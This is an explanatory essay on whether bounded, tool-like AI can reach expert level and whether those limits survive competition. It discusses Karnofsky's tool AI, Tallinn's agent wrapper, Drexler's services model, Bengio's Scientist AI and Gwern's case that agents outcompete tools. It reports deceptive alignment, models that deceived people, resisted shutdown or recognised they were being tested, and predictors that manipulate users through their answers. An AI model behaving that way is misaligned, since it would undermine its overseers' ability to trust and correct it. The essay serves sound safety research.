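# Whether narrow, tool-like AI can match experts without open-ended autonomy

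## What makes an AI system narrow, tool-like or autonomous

A narrow AI system is built or trained for one field or task and can do little outside it. Examples include chess programs and software that looks for tumours in X-rays. A general-purpose model can work in many fields or can be adapted to do so. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, companies have also been turning such models into agents, which carry out tasks on a computer step by step, whereas earlier versions only answered questions about such tasks.

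Some researchers think society can have most of the benefit of AI without giving it open-ended autonomy. Their case rests on two claims. The ability claim is that bounded systems, which either work in only one field or only give answers that people then act on, can match or exceed human experts in particular fields. The stability claim is that these limits will stay in place once companies compete and customers want AI to do more for them.

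The ability claim can be true while the stability claim is false. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads breast scans as well as its radiologists do, and a radiologist signs off each result before a letter goes to the patient. For this one task, the ability claim holds. Now suppose the sign-off takes two days, a rival clinic sends its letters within the hour, and the hospital responds by letting the program send the letters itself. The program reads scans exactly as well as before, but the limit has gone. (A limit is any restriction on a system's field, on the actions it may take or on its freedom to act without approval, whether it comes from the design, a company's rules or the law.)

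Commenters raised this worry in a 2012 forum thread, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. One predicted that tools would not stay tools for long, citing autopilots, high-frequency trading programs and guided missiles as cases where machines' speed and skill had already led people to let them act. Another pointed out that anyone with the technology to build a very capable tool could also build a very capable agent. These comments rest on a handful of examples, so they show that there is pressure to let machines act but give little indication of how strong it is.

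### Breadth, competence and autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) separates three properties that talk of "advanced" AI tends to blur. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, intelligence is how well it does them, and autonomy is how much it does between one human decision and the next. His argument builds on this distinction, which he also uses to reinterpret the initials AGI. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks its developers never specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. It has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.

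Aguirre's examples show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has strong intelligence but almost no generality. Self-driving cars have autonomy without generality. Aguirre rates GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, as general but neither expert nor autonomous. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, adds the example of a bot that bids in auctions, which acts by itself but is neither broad nor especially capable.

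Aguirre sees acute danger in systems where all three are high at once. He says only humans have had this combination so far, and that software with it could replace people outright. He wants the law to keep developers from building such systems. His account of the danger is rough, because competence in some fields can be dangerous by itself. He partly concedes this in a footnote that suggests stricter scrutiny for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own.

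Researchers often measure the three properties as if they depended on one another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field's definitions and tests, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a system that does well on hard tasks scores as more autonomous even if no one lets it act alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, object to this. They treat autonomy as a design decision, the extent to which developers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest level.

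In their running example, the user's role changes while the model, its capabilities, its software tools and the request stay the same. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, they plan the work, and the agent proposes search terms and summarises reports on demand. When the user is a consultant, the agent writes the plan, carries it out and asks the user questions, and the user may have no direct way to take over.

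Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of actions open to a system. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and very little power. An agent with a web browser and a code interpreter is far more powerful, but it is less autonomous if it needs its user's agreement before each action. This requirement is an approval step, a point at which a person must agree before the system's output takes effect. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from a large enterprise, makes a similar distinction by rating what an agent can do on one scale and what it may do on another. The capability rating informs the permission rating but doesn't determine it.

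These definitions differ on whether a system's potential for modification counts, which bears on the stability claim. Feng and colleagues score a system as its developers configured it, while Aguirre calls a system "passive" only if it would remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". A strong language model in a chat window has low autonomy by Feng and colleagues' standard. Whether it is passive by Aguirre's standard depends on how much work it would take to connect it to a command line, and he writes that wrappers can make agents out of language models. He also thought, in early 2025, that general models had stayed tool-like largely because they were not yet competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions. If he was right, some of their apparent restraint was due to limited competence and would disappear as the models improved.

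The design standard is good enough for testing the ability claim, which concerns only what a system achieves with its limits on. Whether those limits last is a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on how easy they are to remove.

### Tool mode and agent mode

The usual definition of a "tool" AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and he was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of superhuman AI. He described tool and agent as two programs with the same first instruction:

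1. "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D."

The tool and the agent first differ in the second instruction. The tool's is "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", and the summary should include what Action A is, its probable intermediate outcomes, and which other actions also score well on P. The agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A."

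A program in tool mode and a program in agent mode both find A* = argmax P(A | D), the action with the highest score given the data. The tool-mode program shows A* to a person, who decides whether to act on it, while the agent-mode program carries A* out. The two differ only in what happens after A* is found, so a tool can be as intelligent as an agent that runs the same first step.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Nothing in the program would make it trick the driver into accepting its first suggestion. He also used Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to show that one system can run in both tool mode and agent mode. Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which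 he counted as agent mode. In tool mode, it could have listed its top candidates with their scores instead. Karnofsky believed that tool mode would suffice even for AI of very general ability.

The data set D in this definition is fixed. If more data would improve the answer, the tool reports what it would collect and why, and a person decides, though Karnofsky allowed it a short list of safe data-gathering actions chosen beforehand. He added that people could drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown that the tool's proposals worked as intended. So even in the founding account of tool AI, Karnofsky expected people to drop approval steps as the tool succeeded. He saw this as careful engineering, one domain at a time, and he may be right, but it also gradually weakens the limit on what the tool can do without approval.

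Programmers must also be able to separate calculating from executing. In 2012, Karnofsky thought this was possible for most or all software, and he suspected, without much confidence, that it was possible for intelligence in general. A language model has no table of scored actions to print out, but programmers can make the separation in the scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds the model inputs, calls tools and acts on its outputs. When the model produces a line of text, such as a command to delete a file, the scaffold either shows it to the user or runs it. Switching between the two can take just a few lines of code.

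*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) argues that showing a plan to a person helps only if the person can judge it. The best plan that a very capable system finds for a large goal will rarely be as readable as a route on a map. It may be a long run of commands, emails and research grants, so the reader depends on the system's own summary of where it leads. Armstrong was imagining a superintelligent planner, for which a bad summary could be catastrophic. Most real tools fall between that case and a suggested route or chess move, where the problem hardly arises because people can check the suggestion against what they already know.

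### Searching, playing and acting

Internal search means trying out possibilities inside a computation. A route planner tries out many journeys without moving a car, and a Go program plays through sequences of moves on a board that exists only in memory. This kind of search can be enormous without affecting anything outside the computation. One rough test is to ask what would change in the world if the program ran and nobody read its output. A route planner would change nothing beyond using some electricity, while a self-driving car's program would still move the car.

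The word "agent" obscures the difference between tool-like and autonomous systems because its definitions vary so widely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a motion-sensitive light switch. A much stricter 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile each system on four scales (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) rather than classifying it as an agent or not.

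AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, attribute its strength partly to learning without human examples. They call it an artificial agent, which is reasonable because it chose moves and learned from the results. But its goal was to win under fixed rules that defined every legal move, and each game came to an end. Open-ended agency means pursuing goals over long periods by means the system chooses, with no fixed list of permitted actions. A program can be superhuman at games like chess without having open-ended agency.

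Many working systems lie between the two. Chai and Railton observe that a passenger tells a driverless car where to go and an engineer gives a coding agent its task, so people still set the end goal and the system works out the sub-goals and the plan. The car acts in only a few ways, by steering, braking and accelerating, but a coding agent with a command line can write and run new programs, and nobody can list in advance everything those programs might do.

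### Expert level and an expert's job

A system reaches expert level when it performs as well as qualified specialists on a measure those specialists accept. Aguirre argues in *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that people differ too much at any kind of mental work for a single "human level" to exist, and that a machine may be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. The definition therefore has to specify a task and a group of people.

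Doing an expert's job takes more than performing one task well. Aguirre's list includes doing economically valuable work independently, creating new knowledge, and producing technical work that others can rely on, with few silly mistakes. A radiologist reads images, but also decides which further images to order, talks to frightened patients and notices when a referral makes no sense. A test of image reading measures only the first of these abilities.

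The gap is wider than test scores suggest because long tasks require reliability over many steps. If a task has *n* steps, each with probability *p* of going right, and one error ruins the result, the chance of success is *p* to the power *n*. In Aguirre's example, a task with 20 steps at 97 per cent each succeeds about 54 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. Both assumptions are too pessimistic for a programmer who runs tests or a doctor with colleagues. Still, the formula explains how a system can outperform specialists on single questions but fail at a week of their work.

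None of this counts against the ability claim, which is only that tool-like AI can reach expert level in specific fields. Aguirre accepts the gap in his defence of tools, saying that physics already has physicists and that they need better instruments.

### Five cases

The table scores five kinds of system on breadth, competence, permitted actions and approval steps. The scores describe typical arrangements, and individual products vary.

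| System | Breadth | Competence | Permitted actions | Approval steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Very narrow | Expert level or better at its task | None; it outputs a predicted structure | Scientists decide on every use |
| Go program (AlphaGo) | Very narrow: one game | Better than any human player | Legal moves on the board | None during a game |
| Mammogram reader | Very narrow: one kind of image | Up to expert level at reading scans, depending on the product | Marks or scores an image | Usually a radiologist decides |
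| Self-driving car | Narrow: driving, within set areas and conditions | Can do the whole driving task there | Steers, brakes and accelerates on public roads | Passenger chooses the destination; none for single manoeuvres |
| General coding agent | Broad | Expert level on many programming tests, less even on long projects | Edits files, runs commands, browses the web; in a plain chat window, none | Adjustable, from every command to none |

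A self-driving car is narrow but highly autonomous. The model inside a coding agent is general, yet it is passive in a plain chat window, where it can write a program but cannot run it. A system's breadth is therefore a poor guide to its autonomy. A Go program has no approval steps, but this raises little concern because the worst it can do is make a bad move.

Some narrow systems cannot work in tool mode. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the rider had to specify every action, and that in an emergency the car has no time to consult anyone. AlphaFold, by contrast, only predicts, and they note that people do not usually class it as an agent. Success with driverless cars would be evidence that a system confined to one field can perform at expert level, but it would not support keeping a person in charge of each decision, because the car drives without one.

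The scores also depend on what counts as part of the system. If a hospital stops asking radiologists to check the mammogram reader's results, it removes an approval step without changing the software. Developers can also combine several narrow programs into a broad system. Aguirre recommends such composites, arguing that people can monitor how the parts work together. Feng and colleagues describe a small one, in which a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent. They call the chatbot the medical agent's "user", so the agent could consult its user before every step without any person seeing the question after it was typed.

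## Theory: whether expert ability requires goals

A Go program and a protein predictor both reach expert level without choosing their own goals, but each does a single well-defined job. Critics of tool AI doubt that this would work for harder jobs, such as planning a company's strategy or designing a drug. They suspect that a system good enough for such work would have to pursue goals, or that training would give it goals by accident. If they are right, tool AI can match experts only in fairly simple fields, and can't do so in the work where people would find it most useful.

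### Karnofsky's three premises

Karnofsky's case for tools rests on three premises. The first is that a program can work out a plan without carrying it out. The second is that existing software already works this way, so more capable AI can too. The third is that a tool has no wants, and so no motive to deceive its user. In his 2012 essay, he allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. If all three premises hold, better calculation produces better plans without giving the tool any goal beyond the one its user typed in.

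Karnofsky had tried out the argument a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the danger from advanced AI very seriously. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he wrote the tool as a program of a few lines. One function turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. A loop then goes through every possible action, predicts its outcome from a fixed body of data and scores it. The last line reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He also gave a precedent for sudden ability without goals. Computers overtook people at arithmetic very quickly by running procedures that people already understood, without having to rewrite their own code.

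The first premise is true of the program as written, since no line in it carries out an action. The second is less certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, pointed out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most software acts without anyone's approval. A computer reallocates its memory without showing a pop-up, and a car adjusts its own fuel mixture. People think of software as making suggestions because that is the part they see. But these examples weaken Karnofsky's case only a little. They show that engineers often leave out the approval step, while the premise requires only that a capable program can stop at a suggestion.

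The third premise depends on what is inside the prediction function. In 2011, Karnofsky expected people to write it by figuring out how humans predict and running the same method on better hardware. He noted that superhuman chess programs had come about in much this way, because people found the right algorithm rather than because a program taught itself from the rules. AlphaZero later did teach itself from the rules, and language models also get their abilities from training. Nobody can read through a trained network, as a programmer can read Karnofsky's few lines, and confirm that it only predicts.

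### What the short program leaves out

Yudkowsky mainly objected that the short program describes a planner in harmless-sounding English and leaves out the mathematics. He said Karnofsky had not explained how to build four of its parts: one that works out what the user wants, one that models the world, one that searches for plans and one that explains the result.

The search cannot work as written, because no computer can try every possible action. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube, where a program can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns will do. Even so, it took 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. To outdo people on such problems, a planner must do original computer science and write its own code. It will also return a good plan rather than the best one, and its choice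 will depend on quirks of its search method as well as on the user's request. A tool must therefore be more inventive, but it can invent through internal search, so it doesn't follow that it needs goals in the world.

The part that explains the result is a bigger problem for the third premise, because some plans are unreadable, as Armstrong described. In Yudkowsky's example, a planner proposes a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, but people cannot work out that the protein would fold as predicted. They could make the protein and test it, but many plans allow no trial run. Programmers would therefore want to favour plans that users can understand. The program then has to choose among explanations by predicting how each will change the user's beliefs, so the user becomes part of the problem it is solving.

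Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the forecast true. A program that scores explanations by their accuracy could choose this answer. A program that scores them by how well things turn out could choose a false message because it leads the user to do something beneficial. Neither program has a motive to deceive. The manipulation results from the rule that selects the output, and the output affects the world through the reader even though the program never executes anything.

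K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a system can optimise its advice without optimising it to win acceptance. If the system chooses a message *m* to maximise E[U | *m*], the expected value of what happens once the client has read *m*, then the client's reaction counts towards the score and manipulation can raise it. The system could instead estimate E[U | *a*] for each action *a* the client might take, and list the options with their benefits, drawbacks and risks. The client's choice would then not affect the score, so the system would have no incentive to push the client. This deals with the patient's case, although somebody must still decide which of a complicated plan's thousands of consequences to include in the summary. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal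 to people for bad reasons.

Yudkowsky granted that a pure planner might be the best design, but argued that building one safely would take much the same people and mathematics as building a safe agent.

### Tallinn's wrapper

Tallinn saw three possibilities for a system that only predicts. It might be too weak to predict the effects of changes to its own code, in which case he thought it was not really more powerful than its creators. It might predict the effects and make the changes, which would start the runaway self-improvement that the Singularity Institute feared. Or it might be able to improve itself but not do so. He called this last state inherently unstable, because anyone could connect the system to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. This program would repeatedly query the predictor for the action that best serves the goal, then carry it out. In his example, the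 goal is to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the actions are packets of data sent over the internet.

Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he was less sure that a program that could only send data would achieve as much as a well-funded person. He worried more that someone with the only such tool could ask it how to build superweapons and then carry out the instructions themselves.

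The wrapper argument supports the ability claim because it assumes that a predictor can work out how to reach almost any goal without having a goal itself. But it weakens the stability claim. The scaffolds that turn language models into agents are master programs in Tallinn's sense, and people built them soon after the models were good enough to make them useful. Tallinn also expected rival owners to cut the time their tools spent waiting for a person, which is an argument about competition more than about what intelligence requires.

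Later in the exchange, Tallinn argued that Karnofsky's tool was either a narrow system, safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial such as programming or predicting people, or a general oracle that seemed safe because Karnofsky had pictured it only in narrow uses. Karnofsky accepted neither description. He thought that any system, however intelligent, might need trial and error on an evolutionary scale to improve on the human way of predicting. He also thought that individual people might be unpredictable to any intelligence, much as individual insects are to people. He added that an owner could choose not to ask for self-improvements. Today's language models, which program well, fit Tallinn's second description better than his first.

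### General ability from many services

Tallinn's dilemma depends on the assumption that general ability has to be in one system, which Drexler rejects in his report. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, and delivers the result. Together, the services could do anything people might want from a superintelligent agent.

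A fixed set of services would fail at any task that nobody had foreseen, but Drexler argues that services can also develop new services, because developing AI is itself a collection of tasks. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan and none exists. One service gathers and cleans example images, another proposes designs for the model, and others train and test the candidates. People set the requirements and decide whether to accept the product. Each service stops when its job is done. On this account, general intelligence is the capacity to develop new capabilities, and it belongs to the whole system of development rather than to any one program.

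Services that help develop AI can speed up the development of better services, including better development services, so AI progress can be self-reinforcing without any program rewriting its own code. Drexler concludes that self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness even as they became easier to build, because services would already be doing what people had wanted the agents to do.

He separates learning from competence, since a system can learn in one place and work in another. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, can pool the experience of a whole fleet and give every car the result. He also separates what a system knows from what it does. A translation program may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but its task is still translation. A system can therefore use very broad knowledge to perform at an expert level without having a broad goal.

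AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of the report (2019) describes its core idea as looking at the path by which people will develop general intelligence, without assuming that the path must end in a superintelligent agent. In later discussion, Shah disagreed that services could match an agent at every task, because unified agents seemed to him to work better.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019), he called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. He broadly agreed that services would become superhuman in many ways before any single system did. But he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He expected services to converge over time on something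 like a single goal-directed agent, so Drexler's model might be accurate for the early years of advanced AI but not for the dangerous years.

Ngo's trade-off is hard to avoid when the job is running a research programme. A service that plans the whole programme needs broad knowledge and long foresight, which are much of what makes an agent worrying, while many small services need somebody to pass context between them. The trade-off matters less in a specific field, where one bounded service may be enough. Ngo's later write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, starts from the observation that systems far less general than people had expected had solved several of AI's "grand challenges", including chess.

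A single large language model now translates, programs and answers medical questions, which looks less like a set of separate services than a reader of the 2019 report might have expected. Drexler's *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023) includes such models and still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. This lets his view accommodate language models but makes it harder to test, because almost any arrangement of language models and ordinary software would count as a system of services.

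Drexler has never claimed that the model means agents won't appear. In his report, he warned that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services needed more study. In the 2023 restatement, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He defends a version of the ability claim but treats the stability claim as a matter for politics and engineering.

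### Goals that nobody wrote

Karnofsky and Drexler both assume that a system has the goals its developers give it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs score well, regardless of how the network produces them. A network can score well on a wide range of problems by internally searching for ways to achieve some goal, so training might produce such a network even if its developers asked only for good answers.

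The learned goal may differ from the intended one. Suppose developers train a program to find the exit in thousands of mazes, and every exit happens to have a green sign. The program might learn to head for exits or to head for green, and its training score would be the same either way. In a building with a green sign over a cupboard, a program that learned to head for green might go to the cupboard instead of the exit. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system whose learned goal leads it to behave well in training and differently after release, which they call deceptive alignment.

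Even if a tool AI's program only reports predictions, the trained function inside it could therefore produce those predictions for the effects they would have when somebody acts on them. Karnofsky's third premise would then fail without anyone changing the program around that function.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point to experiments in which language models deceived people, resisted shutdown or recognised that they were being tested. They suggest that two parts of training cause this behaviour. Models first learn to imitate human text, which plausibly includes imitating human drives such as self-preservation. Companies then reward them for answers that human evaluators like, which selects outputs by their effect on people. If this diagnosis is right, the experiments are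 evidence about models trained in these two ways but much weaker evidence about predictors in general, and a different kind of training might avoid the problem.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed such training in 2025 under the name Scientist AI. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives it a mathematical form. Its central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor may predict what agents will do, including agents who lie, but it is meant to do so without acting as an agent itself.

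In the first stage, software rewrites the training text as statements that are either true or false, and labels each one as a fact or as something that somebody said. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. If the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the software records that the website stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Even "Hello!" becomes the true statement that a certain person said hello.

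The labels are meant to stop the Predictor from learning to imitate the people in its data. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its writer might, even if the writer is begging not to die. The Predictor must instead explain why the writer wrote the text. Whenever the data record that someone made a claim, training must include "the claim is true" as one possible explanation. A single fact, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure, can explain trial reports, textbooks and patients' posts. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect training to favour facts about the world over imitation of the people who describe it. They present this as an assumption that researchers should test.

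In the second stage, the Predictor learns to estimate

P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, D*ₙ*),

the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to statement *y* in context *x* after starting from broad prior beliefs P₀ and learning from the dataset D*ₙ*. The Predictor's own estimate is Q(*y* | *x*). It can answer at once, or more slowly with the help of a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor judges how likely each step is to be true, and the system averages over several such sketches. In this paper, "honest" means that the answer depends on the prior beliefs, the model and the data, and never on what the answer will bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong.

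The third stage puts a harm check between the Predictor and its users. Designers specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a system with α set at 0.5 would withhold the answer. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is not always true in an emergency ward, and Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis.

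Forecasts can also change what they forecast. If a trusted system predicts that a share price will fall, people may sell and make it fall. To account for this, the Predictor treats publication as an outside event and estimates what would happen if the system published a given number. The scaffold then looks for a number that would still be right after publication. If several numbers would, it chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. It matters that this choice is made in readable code, because self-fulfilling prophecies are one of the few ways a system that only answers questions can steer events.

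### Consequence-invariant training

The design depends most on training being consequence-invariant, which means that nothing in training rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, expected or hoped-for effects of people using its answers. For example, training may penalise a predictor for giving the wrong probability that a bank will fail, but may not reward it because its answers would prevent the failure. This rule excludes reinforcement learning on future outcomes and subtler choices, such as keeping the version of a model that made the fewest errors after release. Observations from after release can enter a later training run, but only as ordinary data.

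The formal definition uses symmetry. Imagine two futures that are equally likely on prior beliefs, one in which a price goes up and one in which it goes down. Swap them, so that every rise becomes a fall, and swap the predictor's answers to match. Consequence-invariant training has to treat the swapped predictor exactly as it treated the original. In symbols, for every relabelling σ that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged,

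ν(σQ*ₜ* | σQ*ₜ₋₁*) = ν(Q*ₜ* | Q*ₜ₋₁*),

where ν is the probability that a step of training turns predictor Q*ₜ₋₁* into Q*ₜ*. If training secretly favoured predictors that push the price up, the swap would turn the favoured predictor into a disfavoured one and the two sides would differ.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves left or right at random along a line, where published forecasts influence each step. A predictor that fully satisfies the symmetry cannot steer the point to position 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the point to zero, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry also does not constrain futures that the past already settles. An imperfect predictor may break the symmetry by making lopsided errors, so the definition constrains the training process rather than every predictor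 it produces. Bengio and colleagues accept that outsiders would find it hard to verify the condition by testing a system's answers.

The rule would also be awkward for a business. Companies routinely compare two versions of a product and keep the one that customers prefer. If a developer did this with a Scientist AI, the choice of predictor would depend on the effects of deployment. The developer would therefore have to give up this common way of improving products, even while competitors kept using it.

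### The bound on dangerous predictors

Removing the reward for steering the world does not rule out a dangerous predictor that arises by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that such accidents are rare. They group predictors by loss, the measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with the harm check in place, using it raises the log-odds of the harm H by more than a set limit. Their most detailed result says that among the predictors that training produces at a given loss,

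share that is dangerous ≤ exp(K + K_init + log N − *d*Ψ).

The last term provides the protection. Among all predictors at that loss, counted equally, at most a fraction exp(−*d*Ψ) show any given pattern of errors that would let the harm through, such as a long run of risky answers that the harm check wrongly passes. *d* is the number of independent ways in which the predictors can differ, roughly the number of questions they answer, and Ψ is the rate at which the fraction shrinks with each one. If N different patterns would let the harm through, the fraction may be N times as large, which adds log N to the exponent. K_init allows for a random starting point that already leans towards dangerous predictors. K allows for training that favours them because some feature that affects training, such as the slope of the loss, happens to correlate with being dangerous.

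With the invented values K = 20, K_init = 5, log N = 10 and *d*Ψ = 60, the exponent in the bound is 20 + 5 + 10 − 60 = −25. Since exp(−25) is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, at most one predictor in about 72 billion is dangerous, even though K = 20 lets training multiply the danger by almost 500 million. If *d*Ψ is halved to 30, the exponent becomes 20 + 5 + 10 − 30 = 5, and exp(5) is about 148. Because a share can't exceed 1, a limit of 148 is consistent with any share of the predictors being dangerous, from none to all.

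The argument therefore depends on *d*Ψ, which nobody has measured for a real system. In the paper's simplest case, the errors of predictors at a given loss are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are a million directions and a thousand of them matter for the harm. On average, 0.1 per cent of a predictor's squared error falls on those thousand. If the harm requires 1 per cent to fall there, the paper's formula makes *d*Ψ about 7,000 and the protection is very strong, but if it requires only 0.11 per cent, *d*Ψ is about 2.4 and the protection is gone. A very large number of possible questions therefore makes a system safe only if the harm also requires errors far more concentrated than those that occur by chance.

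The paper's example is a chatbot for people with mental-health problems, with the Predictor checking each reply. To harm 100 healthy users through 100 critical replies each, the Predictor would have to pass 10,000 bad replies. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and the mistakes were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues warn that these figures are only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. The warning is important because errors in trained networks tend to be correlated. A Predictor that wrongly learned that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless could pass all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger, but argue that such a mistake would conflict with other evidence and so raise the loss. That is plausible for well-studied harms and less so for new ones.

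The mathematics is not in much doubt. Bengio and colleagues call their main theorem simple algebra if one assumes that training does not greatly concentrate dangerous predictors. They suggest ways to test this assumption, such as training many predictors to a similar loss and searching among them for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none would not prove it. They also offer a weaker result that does not need the assumption. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal reasoner, so the system is eventually safe if the ideal reasoner would be safe behind the same harm check. This result gives no assurance about a predictor released before then.

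### What the Scientist AI leaves open

No one has yet shown that the whole design works. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. They argue in principle that the Predictor would lose none of a language model's predictive power, but no experiment has tested this. The paper therefore supports the view that ability doesn't logically require goals, but it gives no evidence that this design can reach expert level.

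Its safety argument also covers only harm that comes from goals hidden in the Predictor. It doesn't cover people who use honest answers to do harm, or honest mistakes. For example, if the data contain too little about a new hazard, the Predictor will underrate the danger and the harm check will repeat the error, because both rely on the same estimates. Deliberate data poisoning and several predictors working together also remain for later work.

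Bengio and colleagues allow the whole system to act as long as the Predictor does not. This is their reply to the objection that expert work often requires action. A scientist runs experiments, looks things up and changes course, and a system that cannot do this might do worse than one that can. The scaffold can therefore search databases or run code when this would improve the answer to the current question. New documents go through the labelling stage first, and the results reach the Predictor only as extra context. If a learned component chooses which tools to call, it must be judged by whether it improves prediction, not by its effects in the world. Training the Predictor on feedback from these interactions would bring back the selection for consequences that the design is meant to remove.

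This reply keeps the Predictor passive but makes the system around it more like an agent. The scaffold could even use an ordinary, untrusted agent to propose actions and the Predictor to veto the risky ones. That would be Tallinn's master program with a harm check inside the loop. The check may make the loop much safer, but the paper's proof does not cover this setup, and the paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

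The Scientist AI is passive but broad. It can assess any claim that can be stated in a sentence, whether about proteins, markets or the likely reaction of a particular minister. Drexler's services keep each system to its own task, whereas this design puts very broad knowledge in one system and relies on its lack of goals for safety. The scaffold limits what it will answer, and whoever runs the system can change the definition of harm or raise the threshold there without retraining the model.

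## Theory: whether tools can compete with agents

A predictor without goals might know as much as any agent and still lose to it in the market. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues that tools will lose because agents are worth more without the slow human step, and because agents learn and infer better by choosing their own data and computation. The speed argument threatens only the claim about stability, but the learning argument also threatens the claim about ability, because it implies that a system confined to tool mode would become less competent than an agent.

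### The slow human step

Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* gets, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). His example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Even an infinitely fast program could then only double the speed.

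A hypothetical office task illustrates the effect. The task takes ten hours, including one hour of expert review, and AI cuts the other nine hours to six minutes. The task now takes an hour and six minutes with review, about 9 times faster than before, or six minutes without it, which is 100 times faster. Skipping the review would have saved a tenth of the time before AI but now saves about nine-tenths, so a manager has much more reason to skip it.

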